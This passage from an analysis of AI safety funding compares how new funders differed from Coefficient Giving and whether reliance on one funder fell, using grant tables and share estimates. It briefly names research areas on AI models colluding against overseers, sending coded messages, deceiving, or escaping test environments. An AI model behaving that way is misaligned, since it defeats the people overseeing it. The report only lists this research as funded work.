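| Schmidt Sciences, 9 of 47 projects | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment Project, 11 of 60 projects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, technical grants in 2025 | $0.5m | $0.3m | 0 | 0 | $1.7m | 0 | 0 | $1.7m |

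Some of these classifications are debatable. FAR.AI is known for research on robustness, but its AI Safety Fund project counts as evaluation because the title describes a measurement. FAR.AI's larger grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund counts as unclear because it could support several kinds of work. The California Institute of Technology's detector of biological threats also counts as unclear because it neither tests an AI model nor makes one safer.

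The nine Schmidt Sciences projects are too few to represent all 47. But Schmidt Sciences described its first 27 projects as developing methods for testing and evaluating language models, so the emphasis on evaluation is probably real. The 11 Alignment Project awards aren't a random sample, because the UK AI Security Institute picked some of them as illustrations. ARIA's row leaves out the £18 million it moved from machine learning into tools. Including that money would make the programme look even more concentrated on proof.

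The table omits the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published its AI resilience grants, and the private donor funds, which publish too little for their grants to be sorted.

### Where the newcomers differed

The clearest difference is that ARIA paid for formal proofs that AI systems are safe, and for software to check them. It had started this programme the year before Coefficient Giving's call, which had 21 research areas, none of them about such proofs. The two funders did share a motive. Coefficient Giving's staff pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because engineers have tested theories of how they work, and said AI needed something similar. But they asked for better estimates and a theory of how models generalise.

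Economics was also missing from the 21 areas. Economists could still have applied, but the UK AI Security Institute wrote questions specifically for them. This probably matters more than being open to unusual applications, since few economists would think a list of machine learning problems was meant for them.

The Alignment Project attracted prominent economists, but it didn't introduce the study of strategic behaviour to AI safety. Game theory already had a specialised funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which lists a grant of $150,974 to Eugene Vinitsky for "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", a project that began in 2024.

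The newcomers also focused more on groups of AI agents. Coefficient Giving's call covered models that collude against their overseers or send each other coded messages, but most of its research areas concerned single models. The AI Safety Fund supported two projects on networks or groups of agents, and the Alignment Project supported another. According to Manifund, the joint call by Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google DeepMind and their partners offers up to $10 million. One of those partners, the Cooperative AI Foundation, had already started funding work on groups of agents, so the newcomers are partly expanding an existing field.

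The answer is less clear for mathematics. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual research and entirely new approaches to alignment, and agent foundations would often fall into one of those two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an older funder, does pay for such work, so this difference between funders didn't begin with the new ones.

The Alignment Project's work on the mathematics of training was less distinctive. Coefficient Giving had already asked for theoretical work on inductive biases, the tendencies that make training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser and Van Roy's work on catastrophic misalignment address versions of this problem. Jiang is studying rare failures, and Coefficient Giving had starred research on estimating the probability of such failures. The methods may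 differ, since Coefficient Giving's staff wanted researchers to use knowledge of a model's internal activity, whereas Jiang is adapting general statistical tools.

By 2026 the largest funder was funding much more of this kind of research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation for rigorous alignment research. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project may have helped prompt these grants, since it showed that hundreds of researchers would apply and Irving had been the British institute's chief scientist, but Coefficient Giving doesn't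 mention any such influence. If it did influence Coefficient Giving's spending, that could be the project's most important effect.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million for research on building limits into AI chips doesn't fit any of the seven fields, and Coefficient Giving's call had no area for hardware. To get leading AI companies to cooperate, the fund has since offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between them, according to Manifund. The inspections would look for security risks, such as a model escaping from the isolated environment where its developers test it.

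### Where they duplicated existing work

The AI Safety Fund's second round closely resembles Coefficient Giving's 2024 portfolio. Seven of its 11 projects are evaluations, most of them about biological threats or cyberattacks, and Coefficient Giving had already spent about $25 million on agent benchmarks that covered both dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's long delay in announcing the grantees contributed to the resemblance, because the calls reflected the priorities of late 2024.

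More evaluations can still be useful because old tests become too easy for newer models and one benchmark can't cover every kind of attack. But an extra $5.2 million for work that already had a large sponsor probably added less than it would have in a neglected field.

Schmidt Sciences' call on inference-time compute also overlapped with Coefficient Giving's, since both funders wanted research on whether people can trust what a model writes while it reasons. One of Coefficient Giving's starred areas was encoded reasoning, in which a model's words carry a meaning that a human reader would miss. In September 2026, Schmidt Sciences returned to a similar problem when it launched GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents develop among themselves.

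Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 15 April 2025, and Schmidt Sciences accepted initial descriptions until 30 April, so a researcher could have submitted much the same idea to both. Coefficient Giving's staff listed Schmidt Sciences' safety programme among other places to seek money, so they evidently didn't mind a second funder working in the same area.

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 interpretability pilot takes up a problem that Coefficient Giving had described a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that don't look inside a model, and asked for research on realistic tasks. Schmidt Sciences requires applicants to compare the two kinds of methods, but only for deception. Its choice of projects could still be distinctive, but by 1 November it had announced no winners from any of its three 2026 safety calls.

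Shared advisers may explain some of the duplication. Manifund lists Ajeya Cotra and Percy Liang among the advisers to Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. Cotra used to manage technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, which also funded Liang's work on Cybench. A new programme advised by the same people is more likely to reach the same conclusions. The subjects are also popular because many researchers consider them urgent. Mercor, which runs a platform for expert workers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Its listed interests include misalignment, interpretability, oversight and whether models know that someone is evaluating them, all of which appeared in the earlier calls.

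### Who received the money

The newcomers differed more in whom they funded. The table counts grants, so a small award has the same weight as a large one:

| Funder | Universities | Nonprofits and other research groups | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 4 (36%) | 5 (45%) | 2 (18%) | 0 |
| Alignment Project, 11 of 60 projects | 9 (82%) | 2 (18%) | 0 | 0 |
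| Survival and Flourishing Fund, technical grants in 2025 | 1 (8%) | 8 (67%) | 0 | 3 (25%) |

Schmidt Sciences is similar to the Alignment Project, because nearly all its known grantees are academics. ARIA's theory teams are also mostly academic, but start-ups and other organisations do some of its applied work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most open to people working alone. The three individuals in the table received about $690,000, or 16% of its funding for technical research.

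Coefficient Giving had already funded university research, including an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. Its 2025 call offered start-up money for new academic labs, which could help a young professor choose AI safety before committing to another subject. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports an award of $412,500 over two years for making AI agents safer and more reliable. That amount is close to the average award in Schmidt Sciences' first group, and a professor might not care much which of the two funders paid.

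The two also recruit from the same universities. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* describes a session where the university's researchers heard about opportunities from both. Ohio State had already won several Schmidt Sciences awards, including $500,000 for a team of three and $92,364 for Sachin Kumar's work on safety at inference time. If Kumar's grant was one of the 20 in the inference-time group, the group's total was at most about $9.6 million, compared with $10 million if every grant had been the maximum size.

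A proper comparison isn't possible because Coefficient Giving hasn't published a breakdown of its recipients. It funds both universities and nonprofits, so the newcomers changed the mix of recipients but weren't the first to fund AI safety work at either.

Some nonprofits receive money from several of these funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as its main supporters in 2025. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Grants of the size that Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund advertised or announced in 2025 would total only about $2 million of the $30 million. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's share isn't public, but Coefficient Giving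 probably provided most of the rest. Because all five chose the same laboratory, the variety of research they pay for is smaller than the number of funders suggests, although FAR.AI is better off with five funders than with one.

People new to the field are harder to count. Judging by discipline alone, up to nine of the 11 Alignment Project awards went to newcomers, but a statistician may have worked on AI for years, and an economist may already have published on AI safety. Schmidt Sciences' grantees include both newcomers and well-known safety researchers.

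Coefficient Giving had also sought newcomers. In 2025 its staff encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the subjects on their list, and said they had seen many researchers move into safety and do important work. None of these funders has published the share of its winners who had never worked on AI safety. They could collect this information by adding one question to the application form, and it would be better evidence than a list of academic departments.

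### How much a title can show

A project's title is weak evidence of its content. If two of the AI Safety Fund's seven evaluation projects were mainly about something else, evaluation's share of the round would fall from 64% to 45%. The outside analysis of Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants has the same problem, because it relied mostly on the grants' names.

The 2025 call is also uncertain evidence because it lists the areas the staff wanted to fund rather than the grants they made. Seven of the 21 areas were about transparency, but if most of the good applications were about attacks and defences, the grants could differ considerably from the list. Relying on the list could therefore make the newcomers seem either more or less distinctive than they were.

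Researchers also change their plans. An economist who sets out to design incentives for AI agents may find that current models don't respond to incentives consistently, and spend the second year measuring how they respond. The project would then be an evaluation, even if its title still described incentive design.

Few results are available to answer this question, because most of the grants began in 2025 or 2026 and academic papers often appear well after the work is finished. Even a good paper may not show what a particular grant achieved, because a researcher with three funders can credit all of them for the same experiment.

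The best-known result from the new funders so far is probably the virology test, which is an evaluation, the type of work Coefficient Giving was already funding most heavily in 2024. The proofs funded by ARIA and the economics research funded by the Alignment Project are more distinctive, but AI companies are not known to use any results from either as widely as the virology test. Theoretical work usually takes longer, so the comparison is worth repeating in a few years, and for now it is only weak evidence that the more unusual grants were a mistake.

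## Whether reliance on one funder fell

New funders could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving even if they only paid for research it already supported. Whether they did depends on what dependence means. It could mean that Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's money, or most of a typical grantee's budget. It could also mean that researchers it turns down have nowhere else to apply, or that its staff decide which projects happen, whoever pays for them. These can change separately. If Moskovitz gave everything through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, for instance, the money would come from the same source, but different people would choose the projects.

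### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

Manifund keeps a table of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what it expects them to give in 2026. These are the figures from 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
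| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million |
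| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. Its own giving more than doubles, but other funders' combined giving grows more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

One funder's share doesn't show whether the rest of the money comes from one other funder or from many small ones. The effective number of funders takes every funder's share into account. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If two funders each give half, the squares are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5, so the effective number is 2. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the squares add up to 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2.

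In 2025 Coefficient Giving's squared share of funding was 0.52 and the other funders' squared shares added only 0.02, so the effective number of funders was about 1.8. For 2026 it is 3.0, which means the field would be about as concentrated as if three funders paid equal shares. Much of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is 62% and the effective number is 2.4.

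### How firm the 2026 figures are

Most of the figures in the 2026 column are forecasts, and forecasts in this field have been inaccurate. In March 2026 the chief executive of Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. By September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

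The other funders' forecasts are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation still hasn't published its AI resilience grants, Longview has withdrawn its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum. Coefficient Giving's share would be 75%, slightly higher than in 2025, if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2026, Longview and Macroscopic repeated their 2025 totals, Astralis stopped at the $60 million it had mobilised by August, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $25 million. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, since Longview still expects a much bigger year. But the share will fall only if the other funders together give more than about $384 million, or 45% of what Manifund expects.

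Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is better supported, and it seems to be for AI alone. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics, but Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately and reports more than $150 million for it so far in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure of $409 million may be too broad, because it combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million would make its 2025 share 69%.

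The totals also depend on whether grants are counted when they are committed or when they are paid. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, and some of its largest grants pay out over two or three years, so its grantees will not receive the full $1 billion in 2026. They will also receive money from earlier multi-year grants, so it is unclear whether counting payments would give a higher or lower share.

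The table leaves out state programmes. ARIA's £59 million, spread evenly over the life of its programme, is about $23 million a year, and the Alignment Project's awards add about $36 million in 2026. Including both lowers Coefficient Giving's share by two or three percentage points in each year. Manifund also leaves out Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If Nvidia delivers $50 million of computing a year, it will contribute more than either state programme, though researchers can't use computing to cover salaries.

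Some money appears in the table twice. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's website in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and now also makes grants, gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving. Even if all of BlueDot's grants were counted twice, the overlap would be about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total.

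Moskovitz's other gifts matter more. He is supplying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding this $34 million to Coefficient Giving's total raises its share to 56% and lowers the effective number of funders to 2.9.

| Way of counting | 2025 share | 2026 share |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 72% | 54% |
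| Without the OpenAI Foundation | 72% | 62% |
| With Coefficient Giving's own AI total for 2025 | 69% | 54% |
| With the two British state programmes | 69% | 52% |
| With Moskovitz's other gifts added to Coefficient Giving's | 72% | 56% |
| With the low forecasts for five other funders | 72% | 75% |

The share probably fell, because it falls under every count except the one that assumes several funders will badly miss their plans. How far it fell is much less certain.

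### Technical research alone

Manifund's table includes policy work, training and public communication, so it may be a poor guide to technical research. No funder except Coefficient Giving publishes an annual technical total, but a rough comparison is possible:

| Funder | Technical research, 2025 | Technical research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $157 million | About $450 million |
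| Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund | $11 million to $53 million | $34 million to $170 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $0 to $63 million |
| Alignment Project | $0 | $36 million |
| ARIA | $23 million | $23 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $5 million | $0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $4 million to $10 million | $8 million to $19 million |
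| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $5 million to $14 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 61% to 75% | 57% to 78% |

Several of these figures are guesses that depend on an assumed share of each funder's money going to technical research. For Coefficient Giving in 2026, the assumed share is 45% of its AI money, as in 2025. For the private funds, it is between 10% and 50% of their giving, and for the OpenAI Foundation, it is at most 25%. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it is the 12% to 30% that went to technical work in its 2025 round, and the same range is used for Lightcone Commons.

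The 2025 and 2026 ranges for Coefficient Giving's share overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that it fell. An 18-point fall, like the one in Manifund's figures, would require most of the guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

Technical research probably became more dependent on Coefficient Giving between 2024 and 2025, even though several new funders were starting up. Coefficient Giving's technical grants grew 3.4 times, so its share rose unless everyone else's combined technical giving grew at least as fast. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million was new, and Longview more than doubled its giving. But the AI Safety Fund's second round was only slightly larger than its first, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total fell, and the Alignment Project hadn't yet announced its awards.

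### What happens to a grantee's budget

The field could have many funders while each grantee still depended on one of them. FAR.AI raised $30 million from five main supporters and said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that diversified funding would make it more resilient. It didn't say how much each supporter gave, so it could still depend mostly on one of them.

Coefficient Giving's part included at least two grants. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records one of $6.65 million over two years for events, outreach and other programmes that bring researchers together. That grant alone is about 22% of the $30 million. Another was to expand FAR.AI's technical research team.

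The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund probably gave only about $2 million between them, so more than $21 million must have come from Coefficient Giving's research grant, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and any smaller donors. Coefficient Giving supplied less than half of the $30 million only if the centre and the smaller donors gave over $13 million, which is possible but would be surprising, since Schmidt Sciences spent less than that on its first 27 projects. If Coefficient Giving supplied $27 million, FAR.AI's effective number of funders would be about 1.2, even though five are named.

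The smaller grants still have some value, because a funder that has already assessed FAR.AI could increase its support faster than one that hasn't. But none of the three smaller funders could replace a grant of $20 million or more, because a grant that size would take most of each funder's annual AI safety budget or exceed it.

Other grantees are growing in ways that make their funding harder to replace. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models safe even if they are working against their overseers. That is about $35 million a year, roughly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in its entire 2025 round. The staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch had received less than half that amount from Coefficient Giving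 over the previous four years.

BlueDot is less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million, of which a 2025 grant from that funder accounts for $25.6 million, or 36%. It has since received at least one more grant from the same funder, so the true share is higher. But BlueDot mainly does training, so its finances may be weak evidence about those of a research laboratory.

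Grantmakers know that grantees want other sources of money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) to attract job applicants. When a commenter asked why good organisations still had funding gaps, he replied that some were trying to diversify their funding, and that money from other funders was "scarcer" than Coefficient Giving's. He also said that some extra spending fell below Coefficient Giving's bar for funding, and that its staff hadn't had time to reconsider organisations whose needs had recently grown.

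Coefficient Giving is making its grantees larger now because it expects a large increase in philanthropic money and thinks organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. It acknowledges that it doesn't know how much money will come or when. If the money comes, Redwood and Epoch will be working organisations that new donors can fund, and Coefficient Giving's share of their budgets could fall without job losses. If it doesn't, the field will have several organisations that only Coefficient Giving can afford. Expanding now seems a reasonable bet, since the research may also be urgent, but it makes grantees more dependent on Coefficient Giving in the meantime.

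### Resolution

The largest example is Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, originally called Sequent. Its $160 million grant is the biggest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. Resolution says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need.

Resolution plans to use AI models to speed up the mathematical theory of alignment. It argues that models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theorists have more ways to check whether an answer is right than researchers trying to improve a test score. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof that a model proposes. Resolution will also run small and medium-sized experiments, but it won't train large models. It would consider it useful to find evidence that alignment is harder than people hope.

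The Alignment Project funded 60 projects at many institutions, and most of the researchers on them have other work. Resolution wants a large group of researchers working together full-time, because it thinks AI companies are moving too fast for theory to continue at academic speed. It will pay well above most nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the value of shares in a leading AI company.

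Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, about as long as the Alignment Project gave applicants to write their first short proposal. It would be very hard for a government programme with several partners to award that much money that quickly. Having more funders would mean losing some of the speed that a single large funder offers.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to begin with. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in the project, Resolution would have to replace its entire budget, and for now few other funders in Manifund's table could afford to help. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources after it has shown some success. This may be hard, because few donors can give $50 million a year, and those who can may want to see that Coefficient Giving is staying.

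Resolution will use a small part of its base grant to fund alignment research elsewhere. Researchers whom Coefficient Giving overlooked could benefit if Resolution's mathematicians recognise the value of their work. The money would still come from Coefficient Giving, but different people would choose the projects.

### Where a refused applicant can go

A researcher whom Coefficient Giving refuses needs a funder that accepts applications, and most of the new money comes from funders that don't. Manifund lists six that take general applications:

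- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- Lightcone Commons
- BlueDot
- the GTR AI Safety Fund
- Manifund
- the Long-Term Future Fund's successor

Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or one-sixth of the money from sources other than Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for most of the rest, and their staff usually find projects themselves.

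Researchers can also seek funding through requests for proposals, but few were open for technical research at the start of November 2026. Schmidt Sciences had closed all three of its 2026 safety calls, the Alignment Project had dropped its second round, and the AI Safety Fund had no call open for its remaining money. Coefficient Giving hadn't reopened the technical call that closed in April 2025. ARIA was still taking applications for cybersecurity. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, was offering American universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

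This is partly due to timing, since a researcher looking in May would have found two Schmidt Sciences calls open. But Coefficient Giving has also changed how it works. Muehlhauser says it closed one request for proposals so that staff could spend more time identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders for them. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, which offers people $200,000 to more than $200 million to start AI safety organisations. This helps founders more than it helps a professor who wants to pay two students.

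The situation is different for people who need very little money. The Long-Term Future Fund used to be the obvious place for them to apply. It made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The fund was never fully independent of Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 40% of its money in 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. But its managers made their own decisions and funded people whom larger funders would not have had time to consider.

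The Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives several reasons for the closure. The managers had other work that they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, also created legal work or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The lead manager had begun to avoid grants that would be awkward for the charity. The announcement doesn't mention a shortage of good projects as a reason. An independent funder with good judgement and willing donors can therefore still fail to fund unusual people, because whoever processes the grants has to take on the legal work and reputational risk.

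About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, a replacement launched by EA Funds, the old fund's parent programme. The new fund takes applications at any time and usually gives less than $150,000. Its managers argue that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone runs a pilot. They also argue, correctly, that many large funders don't make grants that small. But they began with only about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000, and they hadn't published any grants by 1 November.

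BlueDot has filled some of the gap. By November it had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to help people move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. It decides on rapid grants in five days on average. These sums can pay for computing or let someone leave a job for a few months, but most can't pay for a year of research. BlueDot also depends partly on Coefficient Giving, which in September gave BlueDot responsibility for Coefficient's own career-transition funding, so applicants who might once have tried both organisations can now apply only to BlueDot.

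Demand for small grants is much greater than supply. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applications. If the other endorsed projects needed similar amounts, funding them all would have taken another $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit that year.

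Small donors also have fewer ways to support an alternative to the largest funders. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to choose projects for its donors, and both are closing. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which specialises in nuclear weapons policy, was ready for assessment. Some donations that arrive after September 2026 will therefore have to wait until 2027. The amounts are probably modest, but thousands of small donors are one of the few sources of money that a fall in one company's share price can't eliminate.

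An applicant refused funding in 2026 has more places to try than one refused in 2023, especially if the project is very small or the organisation is new. Ordinary research projects that cost a few hundred thousand dollars and don't fit a current call are still difficult to fund.

### Who chooses the projects

Coefficient Giving probably has more influence over funding decisions than its share of the money suggests. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, with further grants coming from dozens of other AI safety funders that Coefficient Giving advises, some of which have billions to give. Across all causes, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount. Some of the donors it advises may also appear in other rows of Manifund's table, where their money looks independent.

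However, a funding decision at Coefficient Giving can depend on who handles it, and a researcher might find one member of staff much more receptive than another. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so two grantmakers with different tastes can fund quite different work. One team plans for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years, while the others are organized by subject.

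The move towards creating organisations increases reliance on the funder. Researchers propose the ideas when a funder chooses from applications, but the funder supplies the idea as well as the money when its staff decide which organisation is missing and then recruit the founder. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has warned against treating grantees almost like subcontractors who fit into the funder's plan, and wants staff to stay open to what grantees know. The new method makes that good intention harder to follow.

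Several of the alternatives also share decision-makers. Oliver Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund and now runs Lightcone Commons, where he is also an evaluator. Caleb Parikh, who used to head the Long-Term Future Fund, advises its successor and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs the successor, also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and previously led the AI grantmaking programme at Astralis. Lightcone Commons imported most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications with the applicants' permission. This saves applicants from filling in another form, but they may be assessed again by people they have already failed to convince.

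Most of the largest funders are not new, either. Manifund expects five funders to give at least $100 million each in 2026. Three of them, Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, were operating by 2019. The other two, the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis, are recent and account for 19% of the expected total, and Astralis seems to do little technical work. Most of the growth therefore comes from people who already had some influence over the field.

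The Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing research to develop deep views of their own, and find it hard to notice when they are wrong. The fund therefore relied mostly on people who did such work and made grants part-time. Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still work this way, but their evaluators have struggled to find enough time. Coefficient Giving's full-time staff have more time, and they also have years of private information about their grantees.

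The commenter who asked Muehlhauser about funding gaps had sometimes been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and was puzzled that Coefficient Giving was so short of grantmakers if part-time evaluators could choose good grants in a month or two. If they couldn't, the commenter thought the fund might be doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that many of the fund's grantees had already received money from Coefficient Giving, and that he knew of specific reasons to doubt some of the others. He also said that his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than assessing applications.

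Part-time evaluators can make more mistakes than full-time staff and still be worth having if they make different ones. But they add less variety if many of their grants go to organisations that Coefficient Giving already supports. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving should tell the fund why it had passed over particular applicants. This would prevent some bad grants, especially where Coefficient Giving has private evidence of a problem, but it would also make the evaluators less likely to back applicants whom Coefficient Giving had misjudged. It would be safer for Coefficient Giving to share the evidence without its judgement of the applicant.
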